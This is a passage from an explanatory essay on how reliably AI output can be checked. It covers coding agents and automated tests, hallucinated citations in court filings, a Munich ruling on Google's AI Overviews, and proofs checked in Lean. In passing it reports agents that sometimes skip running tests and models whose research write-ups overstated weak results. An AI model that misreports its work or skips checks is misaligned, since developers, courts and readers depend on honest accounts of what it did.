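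He is more explicit about disclosure. In the newsletter issue that mentions Halupedia, he recommends human.json, a small file that website owners can publish to state that people wrote their site and to vouch for other sites. A browser plugin, written by a programmer named Dealmeida, reads the file and shows visitors whether any site they already trust has vouched for the one they are on. Thompson sees that the owner of an AI-written site could lie, but he is fairly persuaded by Dealmeida's answer that human bloggers won't vouch for such sites, so the liars will be left vouching for one another. He calls it an early-stage idea and expects to see many more like it.

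The scheme depends on bloggers recognising AI text and not vouching for a friend who has quietly started using it. It also leaves open how much AI help is allowed. A blogger who writes every word of an article but has ChatGPT describe the photographs would have to decide whether to publish the file. Human writers can also be wrong, so readers would still have to check whether a page is true.

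## 2026: why programmers can check AI output and lawyers cannot

In 2023 Thompson thought ChatGPT was too unreliable for any serious purpose. By March 2026 he was reporting on programmers who relied on language models for much of their daily work. For "Coding After Coders", which the New York Times Magazine published on 12 March, he interviewed more than 70 software developers at start-ups and at companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. He reports that most developers now rarely write code themselves. They direct coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps.

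### What developers do all day

Two of the developers, Ebert and Brennan-Burke, work at Hyperspell. Excerpts in New Savanna's *AI as coder, reports from the trenches* (2026) describe their routine. They tell the AI in plain English what they want, respond to the plan it produces, and then let the agents work. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does this by dictating to his phone. Avoision's *Coding After Coders* quotes a passage in which the phone lay on the table while Thompson interviewed him. After an hour, Cherny showed Thompson the screen, and ten agents had been changing the code in the meantime. Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?* quotes Thompson describing the job as "more judging than creating".

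Estimates of how much faster this makes people vary enormously. Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer who builds tools for agents, told Thompson he was 10 to 100 times as productive as he used to be. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, puts the company's gain at 10%.

Both could be right. If writing code takes up a fifth of a developer's week, making it instantaneous leaves four fifths of the work and raises output by only 25%. A tenfold gain requires nine tenths of the old work to disappear, which is easier for someone building new things alone than for one of Google's more than 100,000 developers. Thompson found a similar split, with AI writing close to 100% of the code at the start-ups he spoke to but not quite half at Google. Still, Yegge was estimating his own output, which people judge poorly.

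Thompson was surprised by how many developers were happy to stop writing code by hand. His friend Anil Dash, a programmer and executive, told him that AI takes away the drudgery in coding and leaves the human part, while in creative work it does the reverse. An engineer at Apple disagreed, saying that he finds programming fun and fulfilling and that "having the computer do it for you strips you of that". He asked Thompson not to name him because he was criticising Apple's embrace of AI. Thompson also interviewed Simon Willison, an entrepreneur who blogs about programming with AI. In *Coding After Coders*, a blog post named after Thompson's article, Willison (2026) took the engineer's request as a sign that other unhappy developers may be keeping quiet.

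### Thompson's answer to the problem of hallucination

Thompson writes that code has "a unique quality" in that developers can "tether their A.I.s to reality" by making the agents test what they write. He credits this point to software developers in general, and uses it to answer the concern that letting agents release code into the real world might be reckless because models hallucinate so often.

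Thompson briefly quotes Willison as saying "I feel like programmers have it easy," and then, "If you're a lawyer, you're screwed, right?" Thompson then writes that there is no way to check an AI-written legal brief automatically for hallucinations, other than to "face total humiliation in court". He may have been paraphrasing Willison, but the flat "no way" is outside the quotation marks, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

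Programmers can check AI output with automated tests, which are short programs that run other code and report whether the result matches what someone expected. An agent writes some code and runs the tests. If one fails, the software around the model adds the error message to the model's input, and the model revises the code. The loop repeats until the tests pass or somebody stops it. In 2023, Thompson had to run the code and report the errors himself, when he opened his to-do list in a browser and told ChatGPT that the bullet points were missing.

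This loop works very well on one kind of hallucination, in which a model sometimes invents a function, or even a whole software library, that doesn't exist. Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, notes that developers often lose confidence in AI when this happens, but he calls such inventions the least dangerous mistakes a model can make. Code that uses a nonexistent function usually fails as soon as that line runs, and the error message gives the function's name. Yegge found another solution for Beads, one of his tools, that lawyers can't use for invented precedents. Whenever he saw agents try a command that didn't exist, he added it, until nearly every guess was correct.

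### What tests miss

A wrong rule is harder to catch than an invented name. Suppose an agent writes this function to identify leap years:

`def is_leap(year): return year % 4 == 0`

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4, and the function accepts every year where that remainder is 0. Two tests check that it rejects 2023 and accepts 2024. Both pass, because 2023 leaves a remainder of 3 and 2024 leaves 0. But the function also accepts 1900, which is 4 × 475. That year was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

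Adding a test for 1900 makes the function fail, and the agent might respond by rejecting all years divisible by 100. All three tests then pass, but the function wrongly rejects 2000. Only a fourth test would force the agent to find the full rule. Tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and a programmer has little reason to think of 1900, because the original function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A company could use the original for decades without receiving a complaint.

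Agents often write both the code and its tests. Ryan Salva, a senior director at Google, told Thompson that writing a simple test is now tens of times faster. But a model that has the leap-year rule wrong might also write a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, and the wrong code would pass it.

The agents also have to run the tests, and at Hyperspell Claude sometimes doesn't. Ebert keeps a prompt file, a list of instructions that his agents receive before they start. One line concerns pytest, a tool that runs tests written in Python: "Pushing code that fails pytest is unacceptable and embarrassing." When Thompson asked whether the word "embarrassing" helped, Ebert thought it had improved Claude's performance slightly, but he couldn't prove it. A company can be stricter by having its servers reject any code that fails the tests, whatever the agent does.

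### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone filed AI-hallucinated material. It had 116 cases when Willison wrote about it in May 2025, and 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, ABA Journal, 23 November 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334.

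New cases seem to be falling, though. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

Some of this decline may vanish as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 712 when 2025 ended. If these numbers all count the same thing, he has since added more than 230 older cases, and the recent quarters could grow in the same way. The database also can't include fabrications that nobody noticed. In July 2025 Willison wrote about a trial judge who had issued an order based on fake cases before an appeal court stopped the order.

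Some evidence also counts against Charlotin's explanation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't last, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so newer models could still account for the decline in 2026.

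In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford used Charlotin's data to examine 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. About half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Most American practices are small anyway, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, although she points out that they have less support and less time. Lawyers had used ChatGPT in 18 of the 34 cases where the tool was known, but some had used products from the legal research companies Westlaw and Lexis.

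Another 160 American cases, 58% of the combined total, involved people representing themselves. Willison's remark about lawyers applies even more to them, since they may not know that a model can invent a case or how to look one up.

### Checking a brief by machine

Software can check much of a legal brief. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI use became common. They had an agent built on GPT-5 search legal databases and the web for each citation. It found 82.8% of the errors, but the rate depended heavily on the type of error.

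| Planted error | What the checker needs | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database of cases | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database of cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation is inexact | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

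An invented case is much like an invented function, because a search shows that it doesn't exist. Charlotin has built an automatic checker called PelAIkan. Thompson's claim that nothing can check a brief automatically is wrong for invented cases, the error that has humiliated so many lawyers.

He is closer to right about real cases that don't support the claim they're cited for, which resemble the leap-year mistake. Charlotin's database lists a British tribunal decision from November 2025 in which a lawyer had cited one fabricated case and misrepresented four others. At the rate in the table, the agent would miss about one misrepresented case in six. The agent is also a language model and can make mistakes, whereas the test for 1900 gives the same answer every time. Even a perfect citation checker wouldn't show whether the argument was good.

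The agent did poorly on page numbers because free public databases often leave out the official ones, so it had nothing to check them against. Liu and colleagues want courts to make official versions free, which would also help people who can't afford a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription.

### The German ruling on Google's summaries

A German court has considered who should check AI text that a company shows to the public. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the AI had confused them with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich barred Google from repeating the claims.

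German law had treated a search engine as only indirectly liable for the pages it lists. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the search engine had to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because an AI overview contains new statements of its own. Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and added that the feature would be much less useful if people generally considered it unreliable.

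The court thought Google could at least compare each overview with its source pages, much as the agent in Liu and colleagues' study compares a brief with its cases. That might be difficult, because a strict comparison would reject more than half of the right answers along with the wrong ones. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews' answers were correct but that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones.

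The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders defended the ruling in a piece Willison quotes. They argue that a company would be liable if it hired people to write inaccurate summaries, so using AI shouldn't excuse it. But the ruling is a temporary injunction, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

### Proofs and research reports

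Computers can check mathematical proofs as well as code. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether every step follows from the ones before it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready a day after the models found the proof, and OpenAI published it with the original on 26 October.

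Lean provides a stronger check than ordinary tests. Four tests of the leap-year function cover four years, while a proof would cover every year. But somebody still has to state the right theorem. A programmer could easily prove that the function accepts exactly the years divisible by 4, and the function would still be wrong about 1900.

AI research falls between programming and law, because a program can measure the result of an experiment but can't easily check the prose that describes it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so anyone who read them without looking at the measurements would have thought too highly of the work.

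In May 2026 the New York Times, Thompson's own newspaper, corrected an article that had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. In a note that Willison reproduces, the editors said the reporter should have checked it. Searching Poilievre's speech for the words would have exposed the error, much as searching for a case exposes an invented citation.

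### The objection that nobody understands the code

Willison wrote that Thompson's article "accurately and clearly captures what's going on in our industry right now". He knows the work well, so this is good evidence that Thompson described it fairly. It is weaker evidence that the code is sound, which some developers have since come to doubt.

In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport describes two messages from a senior engineer in Silicon Valley. In the first, sent in January, the engineer was enthusiastic about Claude Code, which had cut a week's task to about two days. In the second, he said that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code looked reasonable, he said, but contained bugs that were hard to spot. It is "famously hard" to understand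 code you didn't write, so it is easy to skip the review when you're under pressure to work faster. The engineer now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI for narrow jobs, including writing tests.

Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports broader evidence for his complaint. A Google research team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that greater use of AI correlated with more releases that developers had to withdraw or patch, though this may be because hurried teams use more AI. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had engineers complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find an agent's mistakes. Engineers who asked the AI questions rather than just having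 it write the code generally did better.

Several of Newport's readers disagreed with him. One has used Claude Code to build many things that run well, some of which earn money, and has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, review Claude's work. Another recommends giving the model tests to check its code against. On Slashdot, a commenter points out that programmers have always had to take over other people's code, often with little documentation, and that Claude is good at summarising it.

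The disagreement may be partly due to the kind of project. The satisfied readers were mostly building new software, which they could organise to suit the agents. A less satisfied reader works on complicated reinsurance software. For one large task, Claude Code made changes that worked for the case at hand but broke all the others. Those cases had worked before, so better tests might have caught the problem.

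Tests would not have helped one reader, a former manager who had recently gone back to programming. The reader used Claude to fix a difficult bug, spent several days reviewing the code and got it through a strict review by colleagues. A week later, the reader could barely explain the fix to a manager.
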